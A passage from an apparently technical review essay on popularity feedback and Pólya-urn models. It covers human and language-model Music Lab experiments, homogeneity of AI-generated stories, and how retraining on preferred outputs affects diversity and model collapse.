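| Backing a crowdfunding project | 80% | 66% |
| Rating a product review | 80% | 48% |
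| Signing a petition | 99% | 52% |
| Judging the length of a line | 88% | 9% |

The last row comes from Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s, in which actors gave an obviously wrong answer before the real participant spoke. Participants agreed with the actors 37% of the time when the actors were unanimous, but only 9% of the time when one person gave the right answer. A population that behaved this way would quickly return to the right answer, even though Asch's work is famous as evidence of conformity.

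The results in the urn-guessing rows are more surprising. Participants earned money for correct guesses, and in theory a rational person who sees several earlier guesses agree should ignore the ball they drew and follow the crowd. People gave their own evidence more weight than they should have under the theory, and this helped the group recover from early wrong guesses.

Van de Rijt then returned to the first two Music Lab experiments. He split each influence world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and calculated the rank correlation between the songs' order in each half and their order of intrinsic appeal. This correlation is 1 if two orders match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. It rose from the earlier half to the later half in 15 of the 16 worlds, on average from 0.63 to 0.78 in the grid and from 0.57 to 0.66 in the ranked list.

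Even people choosing independently would not match the order perfectly, because each world had a limited number of downloads. Van de Rijt estimated that random samples of independent choices would score 0.79 in the later half of the grid experiment and 0.75 in the later half of the list experiment. The grid worlds had therefore nearly reached the score expected from independent choices, while the list worlds were still some way below it and one of them had moved further away. In that world, a song that did only moderately well elsewhere stayed ahead of the song that came first in every other world.

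This doesn't overturn the original Music Lab result, because even when two worlds rank songs in the same order, the outcome still counts as unpredictable if the leader's share is much larger in one world than in the other. Van de Rijt accepts that popularity exaggerates differences in appeal and disputes only that it commonly keeps a worse song above a better one for long. Salganik and Watts found that concentration and unpredictability had levelled off by the end of the experiments, so they did not expect more participants to change the results much.

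Since all of these studies stopped before the process had finished, van de Rijt ran a longer one. He asked people seven questions, each with two possible answers, on subjects such as wallpaper, music, imaginary election candidates and environmental policy. On each question, between 31% and 41% of people who saw no counts of earlier answers chose the less popular one. He then showed 3,457 other people false starting counts that gave this answer a lead of about 93% to 7%. The first hundred chose it about half the time, though this varied by question. By the end, the answer that most people chose without seeing counts was ahead on all seven questions.

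The outcome changed in a further condition, where each participant saw only the answers that two randomly chosen earlier participants had picked. If both had picked the same answer, the system automatically recorded it as the new participant's choice. Suppose 90% of earlier picks went to the worse answer. A new participant then has an 81% chance of seeing only that answer, a 1% chance of seeing only the better one and an 18% chance of seeing both. If people who see both pick the worse answer 55% of the time, the chance that it is picked next is 90.9% and its lead grows, but if they pick it 45% of the time, that chance is 89.1% and its lead shrinks.

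In this condition, people who saw both answers chose the worse one more than half the time on two of the seven questions, and both of those questions locked in. On the election question, 54% chose the worse answer, compared with 40% of people who saw no counts. On the environmental question, 55% did, compared with 31%. Van de Rijt concluded that lock-in usually comes from limits on what people can choose, and less often from a desire to follow the crowd. The result is relevant to any service that shows only a few options at a time.

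### Music Lab with language models

Hashemi and colleagues kept the parallel worlds but replaced the people with 168,480 agents. Each agent was a single run of a language model told to act as a person of a certain age, gender and country with two favourite genres of music. They tested 13 models, using only one in each world. Each model had one independent world of 1,440 agents and 16 influence worlds of 720 each.

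The 48 songs were new ones made by an AI music generator, so no model could have learned from its training data which were popular. Each agent saw all the titles and picked four songs, then read their lyrics and said yes or no to recommending each one. Every yes added one to that song's count before the next agent took its turn.

In eight of the influence worlds, agents saw the titles in shuffled order with the counts beside them, which the researchers call weak influence. In the other eight, the researchers ordered the titles by popularity and told the agents so in the instructions, which they call strong influence. They compared these conditions with the Music Lab grid and ranked list.

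The models followed the counts much more than people had. The researchers used Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the shares in each influence world had moved from those in the independent world. The models' average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and about four times under strong influence. The ratio was smaller under strong influence partly because people's divergence rose when Music Lab ranked its songs.

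The models varied widely around these averages. Five of the 13 were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The other eight diverged 2.4 times as far as the reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5, a reasoning model from OpenAI, came close to the human figure under strong influence. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, diverged more than eight times as far as people did.

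Unpredictability showed a similar split. Under strong influence, a song's share differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between two worlds of the same model, which is more than the average song's share of 2.1%. The difference between random halves of the independent world was only 0.3 points. The models without reasoning were more than twice as unpredictable as people under both kinds of influence. Reasoning models were only modestly more unpredictable than people on average, and under strong influence GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people.

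More capable models were generally less susceptible. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between divergence and a general capability index was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. Hashemi and colleagues expect susceptibility on simple tasks like this one to fall as models improve, but they think harder tasks or pressure from other agents could raise it again.

### How much the first 30 agents decided

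The researchers also asked what best predicted a song's eventual popularity. They correlated the songs' shares in the influence worlds with intrinsic appeal, and the shares among the first 30 agents with the shares among all later agents. The table gives the results for people and four of the models.

| Population | Intrinsic appeal, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Intrinsic appeal, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
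|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

The first 30 agents predicted the ranking better than the model's own preferences did for 12 of the 13 models under weak influence and for all 13 under strong influence. The most extreme case was Gemma 3 4B, where the first 30 agents almost completely determined the ranking and what the model preferred on its own hardly mattered.

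Later choices can correlate highly with those of the first 30 agents even if the first 30 influenced no one. If a model has strong, stable preferences, its early and late agents will choose similarly even with the counts hidden. The stronger evidence of influence comes from models whose early agents' choices predicted later ones well while intrinsic appeal predicted them badly. Gemma 3 4B clearly fits this description, but GPT-5 does not.

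The comparison with people is also uneven here, because thirty Music Lab participants made about 35 to 40 downloads between them, spread over 48 songs, while thirty agents could make up to 120 recommendations. The human figures for early choices are therefore noisier, which lowers their correlation with later choices however strong social influence is.

Hashemi and colleagues repeated van de Rijt's test for self-correction and again found it, in 15 of the 16 human worlds. Some model worlds moved towards intrinsic appeal and others moved away from it, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. The model worlds had about as many participants as the human ones, so the human worlds corrected themselves over a span in which the model worlds generally did not. The model worlds might still have corrected themselves in a longer run.

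One possible reason is that a world of 720 people contains many who ignore the counts. In urn theory, even a minority of independent choosers eventually moves the shares in a classic urn back toward that minority's own preferences. A world made from a single model may contain few such choosers, because the same program reads the counts each time. The personas varied the agents' stated tastes, but may not have varied how much attention the agents paid to popularity. Worlds that mix several models, which Hashemi and colleagues list as future work, would help to test this.

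### Sameness before any feedback

In the independent worlds, where agents saw no counts, the models' choices were already concentrated, which matters as much for AI assistants as the herding does. The average Gini coefficient across models was 0.45, compared with 0.19 for people in the Music Lab list. Reasoning models' choices were more concentrated (0.53) than those of the other models (0.40).

The models least swayed by popularity thus made the most similar choices to begin with. Strong influence raised the average concentration to 0.72 for reasoning models and 0.84 for the others, so feedback added a lot in both groups. But most of the 0.72 was there at the start, so attributing all of it to popularity would be badly wrong.

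The independent baseline was also very stable, with nearly identical shares in two random halves of a model's independent world. A model's built-in preferences can therefore produce the same favourites repeatedly without feedback, as an explanation based on a shared starting point predicts for copies of one model. This doesn't show that different models would favour the same songs.

### Limits of the comparison with people

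The human and model experiments differ in ways that could account for part of the gap. The agents read the lyrics of generated songs instead of listening to songs by real bands, as people did. They recommended songs to others rather than downloading them for themselves, and popularity may reasonably count for more in a recommendation. They also had to try exactly four songs, while people chose how many to try. Under weak influence, the agents saw a list instead of the grid shown to people. Finally, each model's two sets of influence worlds shared one independent world, while each Music Lab experiment had its own.

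Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't draw a firm conclusion about how people and models compare because of these differences, and say that a matching experiment with people is needed. Comparisons between models are more reliable, because all 13 had the same songs and instructions.

Some of the differences may hide how much more the models herd than people do. People strongly preferred titles near the top of a shuffled list, while most of the models showed little such preference, so part of the human response to a ranked list was probably a response to position rather than popularity. Even so, ranking increased divergence in 12 of the 13 models. It may have made the counts more noticeable, or the counts may have made the models attend more to the top of the list. The researchers suggest putting the most popular songs at the bottom, so that an agent drawn to popularity would choose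 differently from one drawn to the top.

They did vary two of their settings. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 for the eight models without reasoning slightly increased both divergence and unpredictability, so the herding did not depend on very random sampling. Letting agents read 12 sets of lyrics instead of four reduced average divergence by 37% and unpredictability by 16%. In the third Music Lab experiment, people who sampled more songs also produced more predictable markets.

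### Other herding among language-model agents

Hashemi and colleagues survey many other settings in which researchers have found conformity in language models. In much of this work, researchers show a model answers from supposed peers and record whether it changes its own. In one such study, all 11 models conformed to some degree, and larger ones were more independent. In another, models conformed more when there were more peers, when the peers sounded more confident, and when the model itself was unsure. Wrong answers from peers also hurt more than right ones helped.

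Such experiments measure how strongly a model responds to a signal that researchers fix in advance. They cannot show whether the response is strong enough to sustain itself, because the model's answer never becomes part of the next model's input.

In a few studies, agents' choices feed back into what later agents see. Zhong and colleagues had 100 agents rate a film in turn while seeing the average of earlier ratings, and the later ratings stayed close to the early ones. Wu and colleagues simulated a question-and-answer site and gave some options artificial popularity. Agents moved towards the popular options, but the counts also reinforced preferences the agents already had. De Marzo and colleagues found that groups of agents could get stuck in a state that went against what the same model preferred on its own. Van de Rijt found that people usually escape this kind of lock-in on a worse option.

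Groups that mix people and models may behave differently from groups of either alone. In a study by Shiiku and colleagues, networks of only AI agents lost diversity as the agents revised one another's stories, while networks that included people balanced creativity and diversity better.

### Scoring the evidence

The two Music Lab designs test the same narrow situation, in which everyone sees a fixed list of 48 songs with a count beside each one, and a song stays on the list even if nobody picks it. Ordinary conversations with an assistant don't show such counts. In the Music Lab setting, the four tests for popularity feedback give the following results.

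| Test | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Does feedback increase concentration? | Yes, in all 16 influence worlds | Yes, in all 13 models under strong influence and 12 under weak |
| Do parallel worlds develop different favourites? | Their shares differ, but their rankings drift together | Yes, and more than among people for most models |
| Does an arbitrary early lead persist? | Usually not, unless people see only some of the options | Apparently, but mostly without artificial head starts to confirm it |
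| Does stronger feedback increase the effect? | Probably, though the layout changed as well | Yes, unpredictability rose in 12 of 13 models |

The first row compares worlds with and without download counts because the trend over time is hard to interpret. After ten downloads, at least 38 of the 48 songs still have none, so the Gini coefficient starts high even if people choose independently.

The results for people only partly meet the second test. Popularity led to quite different shares for the same song in different worlds, which can't be explained by people steadily choosing what they prefer. But the rankings moved towards intrinsic appeal, as they would if feedback were too weak to sustain an accidental lead. Most of the models without reasoning look more like a steep urn, in which early luck determines the winner.

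The third entry is the weakest for the models. Hashemi and colleagues observed early leads that arose on their own, so a song may have led early partly because the model liked it. Giving a few randomly chosen songs extra recommendations at the start, as van de Rijt and colleagues did with donations, would separate the effect of an early lead from the model's own preference.

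## What changes when answers are generated and not picked from a list

Music Lab participants chose from a fixed list of songs, but an assistant asked for the opening of a short story writes a new text each time. This makes it harder to identify what corresponds to each part of the urn.

| Part of the urn | Songs in Music Lab | Story openings from an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | One of 48 songs | A group of similar openings, which someone has to define |
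| Ball | One download | Some of the probability that the model gives to that group |
| Draw | A participant picks a song | The model generates an opening, which the user may or may not keep |
| Adding a ball | The song's count rises by one | The company trains a new version on openings that users kept or liked |
| Who sees the counts | Every later participant in that world | No user |

According to Franchini, the theorems apply exactly to a two-colour process only if a count rises by zero or one at each step and the chance of a rise depends only on the current share. Openings that nobody keeps don't prevent this, because we can treat each addition to the urn as a step, instead of each request. It is harder to decide which openings add to the same count.

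### Which openings count as the same

Two openings almost never match word for word. If every text were its own colour in the urn, no count would rise above one, and there would be no differences in popularity to reinforce. Researchers therefore have to group similar texts, and the concentration they measure depends on how broad the groups are.

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) sent four models five short prompts, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each. In a typical result, a man called Elias has kept a lighthouse for forty years. The table shows how common such stories are under increasingly broad definitions, and the chance that two stories picked at random both fit each one.

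| A story belongs to the group if it contains | Share of the 20,000 stories | Chance that two stories both belong |
|---|---|---|
| "Elias" | 26.5% | 7% |
| "lighthouse" | 51.2% | 26% |
| "lighthouse", "Elias" or "keeper" | 66.6% | 44% |
| Any of 11 common words | 88.3% | 78% |
| Any of 61 common words | 98% | 96% |

Merging groups can only raise the sum of squared shares, so broader groups always look at least as concentrated. The choice of grouping can also affect comparisons between methods. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories from 20 models and measured how often two characters created by the same model shared a name. The average was 7.3%. The figure fell to 0.4% when software rejected overused names, and to 1.0% when a second program reviewed the names and requested changes. Those figures treat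 Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne as different names. When only first names were compared, the rates were 1.0% and 1.1%, so most of the difference between the two methods disappeared.

Names may be the wrong thing to count. *NoveltyBench* (2025) treats two stories with the same plot and different names as equivalent. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* compares creative work by elements such as tone, genre, point of view, theme and structure. A lighthouse story about Elias and the same story about Mara count as one colour if researchers compare plots and two if they compare names.

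Automatic grouping can separate similar answers or combine different ones. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) notes that a strict test of equivalent meaning separates long texts with only minor differences. Its looser test uses a language model to judge whether two texts are similar, then puts all linked texts in one group. If opening A resembles B and B resembles C, all three are grouped together even when A and C have little in common. For computer code, *Functional Entropy* (2026) found that grouping by textual meaning put all the answers to a prompt in a single group for over 80% of Python and SQL prompts. Grouping the same programs by what they did produced many more groups.

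Grouping also affects estimates of the feedback. Franchini points out that groups of colours in a classic urn also follow the classic rule, but this fails for other reinforcement exponents. Suppose two lighthouse openings have 30 picks each and a clockmaker opening has 40. If an exponent of 2 acts on each opening separately, the chance that the next pick is a lighthouse is 53% (odds of 1,800 to 1,600). If it acts on the two themes, the chance is 69% (3,600 to 1,600). The lighthouse theme starts with 60% of the picks, so its share tends to shrink in the first case and grow in the second.

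### One liked opening can change other answers

In a classic urn, each draw adds one ball, but training has no fixed ratio between how often a word appears in the data and how often the model uses it. Hamilton and Mimno could check this for one of their four models, OLMo 3, because its makers publish its training data. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in its post-training data contained any of the 11 common words. "Elias" appeared 53 times per million words in those stories and 2,428 times per million in the stories the four models generated.

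An exponent above 1 would not explain this, because it favours options that already lead, and lighthouse stories were a small minority among fan fiction, video-game stories and much else. Training seems to have favoured them for some other reason. They made up 3% of stories in the examples that the model first learned to imitate, 8% in the data for the later preference stage and 11% in the data for the later reward stage. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, leaving the safest stories. They have not tested this, but it would be steady selection, which does not require popularity feedback.

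Training a model on one answer can also affect other answers, because the same weights produce them all. If a company trains a model on a lighthouse opening that users liked, the model may also write more of the other sea openings that compete with it. A two-colour urn can represent this if each draw adds nine balls of the drawn colour and one of the other. This spillover weakens lock-in, because the shares return to an even split in the long run, although the total number of balls must grow 32-fold to halve a lead.

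An answer's lead on one prompt could spread to other prompts. If training on the lighthouse opening also put more lighthouses into poems about solitude, stories and poems would partly share an urn, and an accidental favourite in one could become a favourite in the other. How far this happens depends on the training, and researchers can measure it by testing topics left out of the training.

Changing one option can affect others within a single task. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues told models to avoid their 20 most common names, matches between familiar names fell from 7.0% to 0.2%, but matches between newer names rose to 1.4%. Google's Gemma model used "Hemlock" 44 times. Meta's Llama 3.3 had rarely named its characters before, but when given the list of banned names, it began naming them and used "Zorvath" 78 times. The instructions caused these changes without altering the models' weights.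 However, a version of Gemma that other researchers had trained to avoid overused names also began to repeat new ones.

### Hidden counts and batched updates

A user who asks for a story opening doesn't see how many other people got one with a lighthouse, so users can't follow popularity, the signal that drove the results in Music Lab. Some feedback remains because users can only keep what the model generates. If they accept whatever they get, the openings they keep have the same mix as the ones the model generates, and training the model on them in proportion reproduces the classic Pólya urn. If they keep asking until they get an opening they like, their tastes affect the mix more.

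Most assistants show one answer at a time, which gives people even less choice than they had in van de Rijt's experiment, where they saw only what two earlier participants had picked. On some questions in that experiment, participants locked in on the worse answer. The comparison is imperfect because people can ask an assistant for something else, but someone who has never thought of a better opening may not know to ask for it.

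Batched updates reduce the effect of early luck. Franchini cautions that theorems about adding one ball at a time don't automatically apply to batches, but a simple case is easy to calculate. An urn starts with one lighthouse ball and one clockmaker ball, and 1,000 draws are made from those two before the 1,000 new balls are added. The lighthouse share will then be close to 50%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. If later batches are the same size and the old balls stay in, the standard deviation never rises much above 2 points, compared with 29 points in the classic urn.

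Batches therefore make it easier for a slightly better answer to win. Suppose lighthouse has a quality of 10 and clockmaker has a quality of 9. After the first batch of 1,000, clockmaker leads in about one world in twenty. When balls were added one at a time, the weaker option still led in about one world in five after a million picks.

This averaging works only for accidents that affect users separately. If a company happened to collect half its ratings from people who love sea stories, every user of the next version could get more lighthouses. The company's rules for selecting data also matter. Franchini models such a rule as a filter that accepts two kinds of item at different rates. If half the openings contain a lighthouse, and the company keeps 20% of those and 40% of the others, openings with lighthouses make up a third of the new training data.

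### Answers that depend on the user

An urn has the same contents for everyone who draws from it, but an assistant's answers depend on the prompt and sometimes on stored notes about the user. These notes can change after any conversation, without a new model version. They can create something like a small urn for each user, in which a few early choices strongly affect later answers.

In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether stored preferences narrow later answers. They took 1,000 preferences from real conversations with chatbots and wrote questions on the same kind of subject in a different setting. Six models answered each question ten times, with and without memory. They counted two answers as equivalent if reading the second added little value for the task.

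The entropy of the answers, which measures how evenly they spread across different ideas, fell by an average of 34% across five memory systems. With memory, all ten answers were equivalent about 34% of the time, compared with about 6% without it. Giving the models the full conversation history left average variety almost unchanged, so much of the narrowing came from how the memory systems selected and presented the preferences.

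This test used preferences that people had expressed, so the narrowing could reflect their real tastes. A better test for urn dynamics would give users a randomly chosen opening and see whether memory made it recur. Even if it did, personal memory can make each user's answers more repetitive without making different users' answers more alike, since one user might end up with lighthouses and another with clockmakers.

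### Urns that admit new colours

Someone may eventually ask for an opening that was not in the urn at the start, such as one set in a lighthouse on the Moon. Several urn models allow new colours to be added. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (Loreto, Servedio and colleagues, 2017) reviews three of them, which differ in how often new colours arrive and whether the old ones keep their shares.

| Model | When a new colour arrives | Growth in the number of colours | Long-run share of an early colour |
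|---|---|---|---|
| Hoppe's urn | When someone draws a special black ball | Logarithmic | Settles at a random positive level |
| Yule–Simon process | At a fixed fraction of draws | In proportion to draws | Falls towards zero |
| Urn with triggering | After the first draw of any colour | Depends on the number of colours added | Depends on the number of colours added |

Fred Hoppe introduced his urn in 1984 to describe the spread of genetic variants. It starts with only a black ball. Drawing this ball adds a ball of a new colour, while drawing any other ball adds a copy of it. If every ball is equally likely to be drawn, the urn has about 7 colours after 1,000 draws and 14 after a million. The black ball's share of the urn keeps shrinking, so new colours do little to reduce the share of a colour that is already common. In the long run, two randomly chosen draws have a 50% chance of matching.

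In the Yule–Simon process, which Herbert Simon used in 1955 to model word frequencies, new colours arrive at a constant rate. Suppose one draw in ten introduces a new colour and the rest copy an earlier draw chosen at random. Each existing colour then loses share on average, because existing colours together receive only 90% of the draws. Even the leading colour's share tends to zero, but it halves only when the total number of draws has grown 1,024-fold. A steady supply of new openings would therefore prevent any one opening from dominating permanently, but it would make little difference over a record of ordinary length.

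*The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2013) introduced the urn with triggering, in which one new thing makes others possible. Each draw adds a fixed number of copies of the drawn colour. The first draw of a colour also adds several colours that were not in the urn. In this way, the first lighthouse on the Moon might lead to one in a desert or at the bottom of the sea.

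The result depends on how many copies and new colours are added. If each draw adds four copies and the first draw of a colour also adds three new ones, the number of different colours drawn grows roughly as the square root of the number of draws, and colours drawn often at the start can keep a positive share. If each draw still adds four copies but a first draw adds more than five new colours, the number of different colours grows in proportion to the draws, and every early colour's share eventually falls towards zero. Franchini describes a later version in which the number of copies added rises over time. New colours can then become unlikely so quickly that they stop appearing altogether.

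Tria and colleagues compared their model with records of Wikipedia edits, online tags, words in texts and songs people played. New items arrived more and more slowly, as the model predicts when copying outweighs triggering. Related items also came closer together in the real order than when the researchers shuffled the records at random, which is consistent with one new item leading to another.

### Does a model's sampling add new colours?

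In the triggering urn, the first appearance of something new changes what can appear later. Sampling alone isn't innovation in this sense, because it doesn't change the model's weights, even when the model writes an opening nobody has seen before.

The opening can still be original. Tria and colleagues say that new things can arise by recombining existing material, though their model does not describe how this happens. A lighthouse on the Moon, for example, combines two familiar ideas. It could lead to many other ideas, but only if it enters something that affects later answers.

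Counting new openings cannot show whether this has happened. Loreto and colleagues note that random sampling from a fixed distribution with a few common items and many rare ones also keeps producing new items at a declining rate. The shuffling test is more useful. If people send the same prompt in separate conversations, the answers from one model version are independent draws, so shuffling them makes no difference, and any new openings come from recombination within a fixed distribution.

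Triggering can happen within a conversation. If a user asks to move the lighthouse to the Moon, the model's next answer builds on that setting, and the user may think of further changes. The effect ends with the conversation unless the assistant stores the new setting in memory, a person publishes the story or a company trains a model on it. In those cases, later users, writers or model versions can build on the idea.

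More random sampling may produce new wording without many new kinds of story. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten language models with stories that people had posted on Reddit. The models' stories were more alike than the human ones, and neither raising the temperature nor telling the models what to avoid reduced the similarity much. If each colour in the urn stands for an exact text, an assistant appears to add new colours all the time, but it may hardly ever add one if each colour stands for a plot.

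### When users gain from being different

Popularity usually makes an option more attractive in an urn model, but it can also make the option less useful. Two writers who submit lighthouse stories to the same magazine may reduce each other's chances of acceptance. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) models users who compete in this way.

In the basic model, everyone uses the same AI tool and each answer has a known value. If several users produce the same answer, each gets less from it. Users can change how varied the tool's answers are through prompts and settings, but they can't change how it ranks them.

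Suppose two writers use the same assistant. A lighthouse story is worth 3 and a clockmaker story is worth 2, but if both writers submit the same kind of story, they split its value. A writer with no competitor would always choose the lighthouse. With two writers, neither can gain by changing plans when each chooses the lighthouse with probability 4/5, because the two kinds of story are then both worth 1.8 on average.

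| Chance that each writer chooses the lighthouse | Chance that the stories match | Average total value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 3.0 |
| 80% (result of competition) | 68% | 3.6 |
| 60% (best for the two together) | 52% | 3.8 |

Competition makes the stories more varied, but less than would be best for the two writers together, because each ignores how a matching story hurts the other. Raghavan proves that both results hold more generally, and that adding competitors makes each user's choices at least as varied. In this example, with equal splitting, the competitive mix approaches 60% lighthouses and 40% clockmakers as the number of writers grows, while the best mix approaches an even split.

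Raghavan tested the model with Scattergories, a word game in which players name something in a category that starts with a given letter. Under the usual rules, only unique answers score, but in most of the tests, players with the same answer shared the points. Playing alone, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time, against 68% for Microsoft's Phi-3.5. With more players, Phi-3.5 did better because it had a wider range of valid answers. A tool that scores lower on an ordinary benchmark can therefore be more useful to people who need their answers to differ from everyone else's.

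Switching models also changed the answers more than rewording the prompt did. Raghavan tried 11 prompts at three temperatures on each of six models. An automatic method grouped the results by how they ranked the possible answers, and the groups matched the six models exactly. All six models were fairly small, and the prompts did not include detailed personal information, which might have changed the answers more.

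Exact matches are rare for longer work, so Raghavan also ran an experiment with image generators. Each competitor used one of four generators to make an app icon from a description, and the image closest to the original icon won. As the number of competitors grew, they spread across more generators and their images became more varied. Competition therefore has this effect even when no two people produce exactly the same thing.

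This implies that users' answers should be less similar where similarity puts them at a disadvantage, as in advertising, job applications or fiction for sale. A parent who wants a bedtime story loses nothing if another family hears the same one. Raghavan gives the example of teachers, who can set similar homework without harm until someone publishes the solutions. The model also assumes that users can work out which answers are crowded, which is difficult when they can't see how often an assistant gives each one. And it keeps the tools fixed, so users' answers can become more varied while the assistant's most likely answers stay the same. If companies trained their assistants on the answers these users kept, crowded answers could become less common, which would work against popularity feedback.

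### The balance for popularity feedback

The differences that weaken popularity feedback mostly reduce the role of luck. Users can't copy one another when they can't see how often each answer has been chosen, and large batches average out their accidental choices. Competition can turn people away from answers that many others use, but only if they know those answers are common and are worse off for using them. New kinds of answer would also reduce an early lead, although a model with fixed weights may produce few of them and the lead can shrink very slowly.

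When the model limits what people can choose, feedback could be stronger than in Music Lab. Users have few chances to choose an opening that the model almost never writes, however good it is. A favourite could also spill over from one prompt to another, and memory could turn a user's early choice into a habit before the next model version arrives.

A company can still repeatedly select what most users like, and batches make that selection more reliable. The move from lists to generated answers therefore favours steady selection over the urn as an explanation for similar answers. Luck would matter most where it affects many answers at once, such as in the choice of raters or training data.

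## The mathematics of retraining a model on the answers users prefer

How much luck matters in a retraining loop depends largely on whether the company keeps its old training data. This is easiest to see without user preferences. Suppose a model has learned only how often to use each of several kinds of story opening, such as those about lighthouses or clockmakers. In each round it writes N openings, and the company trains the next version to use each kind as often as it appeared in those N.

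### Replacing old data or adding to it

Diversity here means the chance that two randomly chosen openings are of different kinds, which is 1 minus the sum of the kinds' squared shares. Suppose the N new openings replace the old data. If someone picks two of them at random, with repeats allowed, both picks are the same opening with probability 1/N. Otherwise they are two independent outputs of the old model and differ in kind as often as before. Each round therefore multiplies expected diversity by 1 − 1/N.

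Suppose the company starts with N openings by human writers, adds N generated ones each round and trains on the whole pool. This is a Pólya urn with batch draws. After round t the pool holds N(t + 1) openings, and the new batch makes up 1/(t + 1) of them. An accidental excess of lighthouses in the batch moves the pool only 1/(t + 1) as far as it would if the batch replaced the pool. These chance movements average zero, so they affect expected diversity only through their squares, and round t multiplies expected diversity by 1 − 1/(N(t + 1)²).

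The table shows how much of the original diversity remains, on average, when N is 100.

| Rounds | New openings replace the old | New openings join the old |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 90% | 99.4% |
| 100 | 37% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | Less than 0.01% | 99.4% |

Under replacement, one kind of opening eventually takes over completely. Each kind's expected share never changes, so its chance of taking over equals its starting share. Population geneticists call this process genetic drift. In the classic urn, no kind ever takes over completely, even though the model draws its next opening in proportion to current shares in both cases.

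How much diversity the model loses depends on the size of each update. If a round moves the model a fraction s of the way towards the new frequencies, diversity is multiplied by 1 − s²/N. In the urn, s falls quickly enough for the total loss to stay small. If s stays at 0.1 and N is 100, diversity halves about every 6,900 rounds and eventually disappears.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) likens reinforcement learning on problems with several correct solutions to a Pólya urn, because the more often a model samples a correct solution, the more that solution is reinforced. The comparison is close only if the updates shrink over time, as they do in the urn. If the updates stay the same size, chance alone can eventually eliminate all but one of the solutions.

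### The model-collapse debate

Model collapse is a loose name for several ways in which models get worse when they train on generated data. It depends heavily on whether researchers assume that new data replaces old data or is added to it. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, analysed replacement in some very simple models. One learns only the average of a random count, and they proved that the learned average eventually reaches zero. Larger batches delay the collapse in proportion to their size. *Context Collapse* (2026) compares replacing old data with keeping it for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. Collapse is certain under replacement, but a model that keeps all its data almost surely avoids it.

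Companies probably don't follow either rule exactly. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) reviewed developers' disclosures about the Llama, GPT and Phi model families and concluded that developers reuse some old data, add new material from the internet and train on a limited selection of the total. In the example above, training each version on a random 100 openings from the growing pool would still leave about 98% of the diversity after 100 rounds.

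A steady supply of outside data also prevents total collapse. Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, showed that the long-run behaviour changes if any outside source, however small, keeps contributing. If replacement continues but on average one opening in each batch of 100 comes from human writers whose mix of openings never changes, diversity settles at about 66% of its original level. With ten human openings per batch, it settles at about 95%.

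Larger batches also slow the loss of diversity. If a company trained on a million openings a round, its model would lose only a millionth of its diversity each time, even under replacement. Rare answers are more likely to disappear. If the model writes a certain opening once per batch on average, there is a 37% chance that a given batch won't contain it, and under replacement it can then never come back. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists this fading of rare patterns among the typical effects of retraining on a model's own outputs.

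### Users with a fixed taste

Preferences can narrow a model's answers even when batches are so large that chance has no effect. People who use image generators such as Midjourney often see four pictures for each prompt and enlarge one, and at least one public dataset, JourneyDB, consists of pictures users chose this way. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when each new model trains on such choices.

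In their model, a user sees K candidates drawn from the current model. Each candidate has a reward r, and the user picks it with a probability proportional to e^r, which we can call its appeal. An answer can fill any of the K places, and it fills each one with probability p(t), its current share of the model's outputs. Once it fills a place, it has some average chance of beating the other K − 1 candidates. Its share of the picks is therefore K times p(t) times that average chance. If the next model reproduces the picks exactly, then

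p(t + 1) = p(t) × H,

where H is K times the answer's average chance of winning from a given place. An answer that wins more than one time in K has an H above 1, so its share grows.

Suppose users see two openings at a time and prefer one about a lighthouse to one about a clockmaker 55% of the time. If lighthouse openings have a share x, each is paired with another lighthouse opening with probability x and is chosen half the time. It is paired with a clockmaker opening with probability 1 − x and is chosen 55% of the time. Its H is therefore 2 × (0.5x + 0.55(1 − x)), or 1.1 − 0.1x. If the share starts at 50%, H is 1.05 and the share rises to 52.5%.

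| Round | Share of lighthouses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 10 | 73% |
| 15 | 82% |
| 22 | 90% |
| 45 | 99% |

If each round were a new version released every eight weeks, reaching 90% would take more than three years. More candidates speed up the process because the favoured style is more likely to be among them. In the limit of very many candidates, each round multiplies the odds of a lighthouse by 11/9, and the share passes 90% after 11 rounds.

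Ferbach and colleagues prove that the variance of appeal falls to zero, so eventually all the model's answers are equally appealing. Their proof shows that each round raises average appeal by at least (K − 1)/K times the current variance, divided by the highest appeal available. If lighthouses have an appeal of 11 and clockmakers 9, which produces the 55% preference, average appeal starts at 10 and can never exceed 11, so the gains total at most 1. With two candidates (K = 2), each gain is at least 1/22 of that round's variance, so the variances of all the rounds add up to at most 22. An endless series of variances can have a finite total only if they shrink towards zero.

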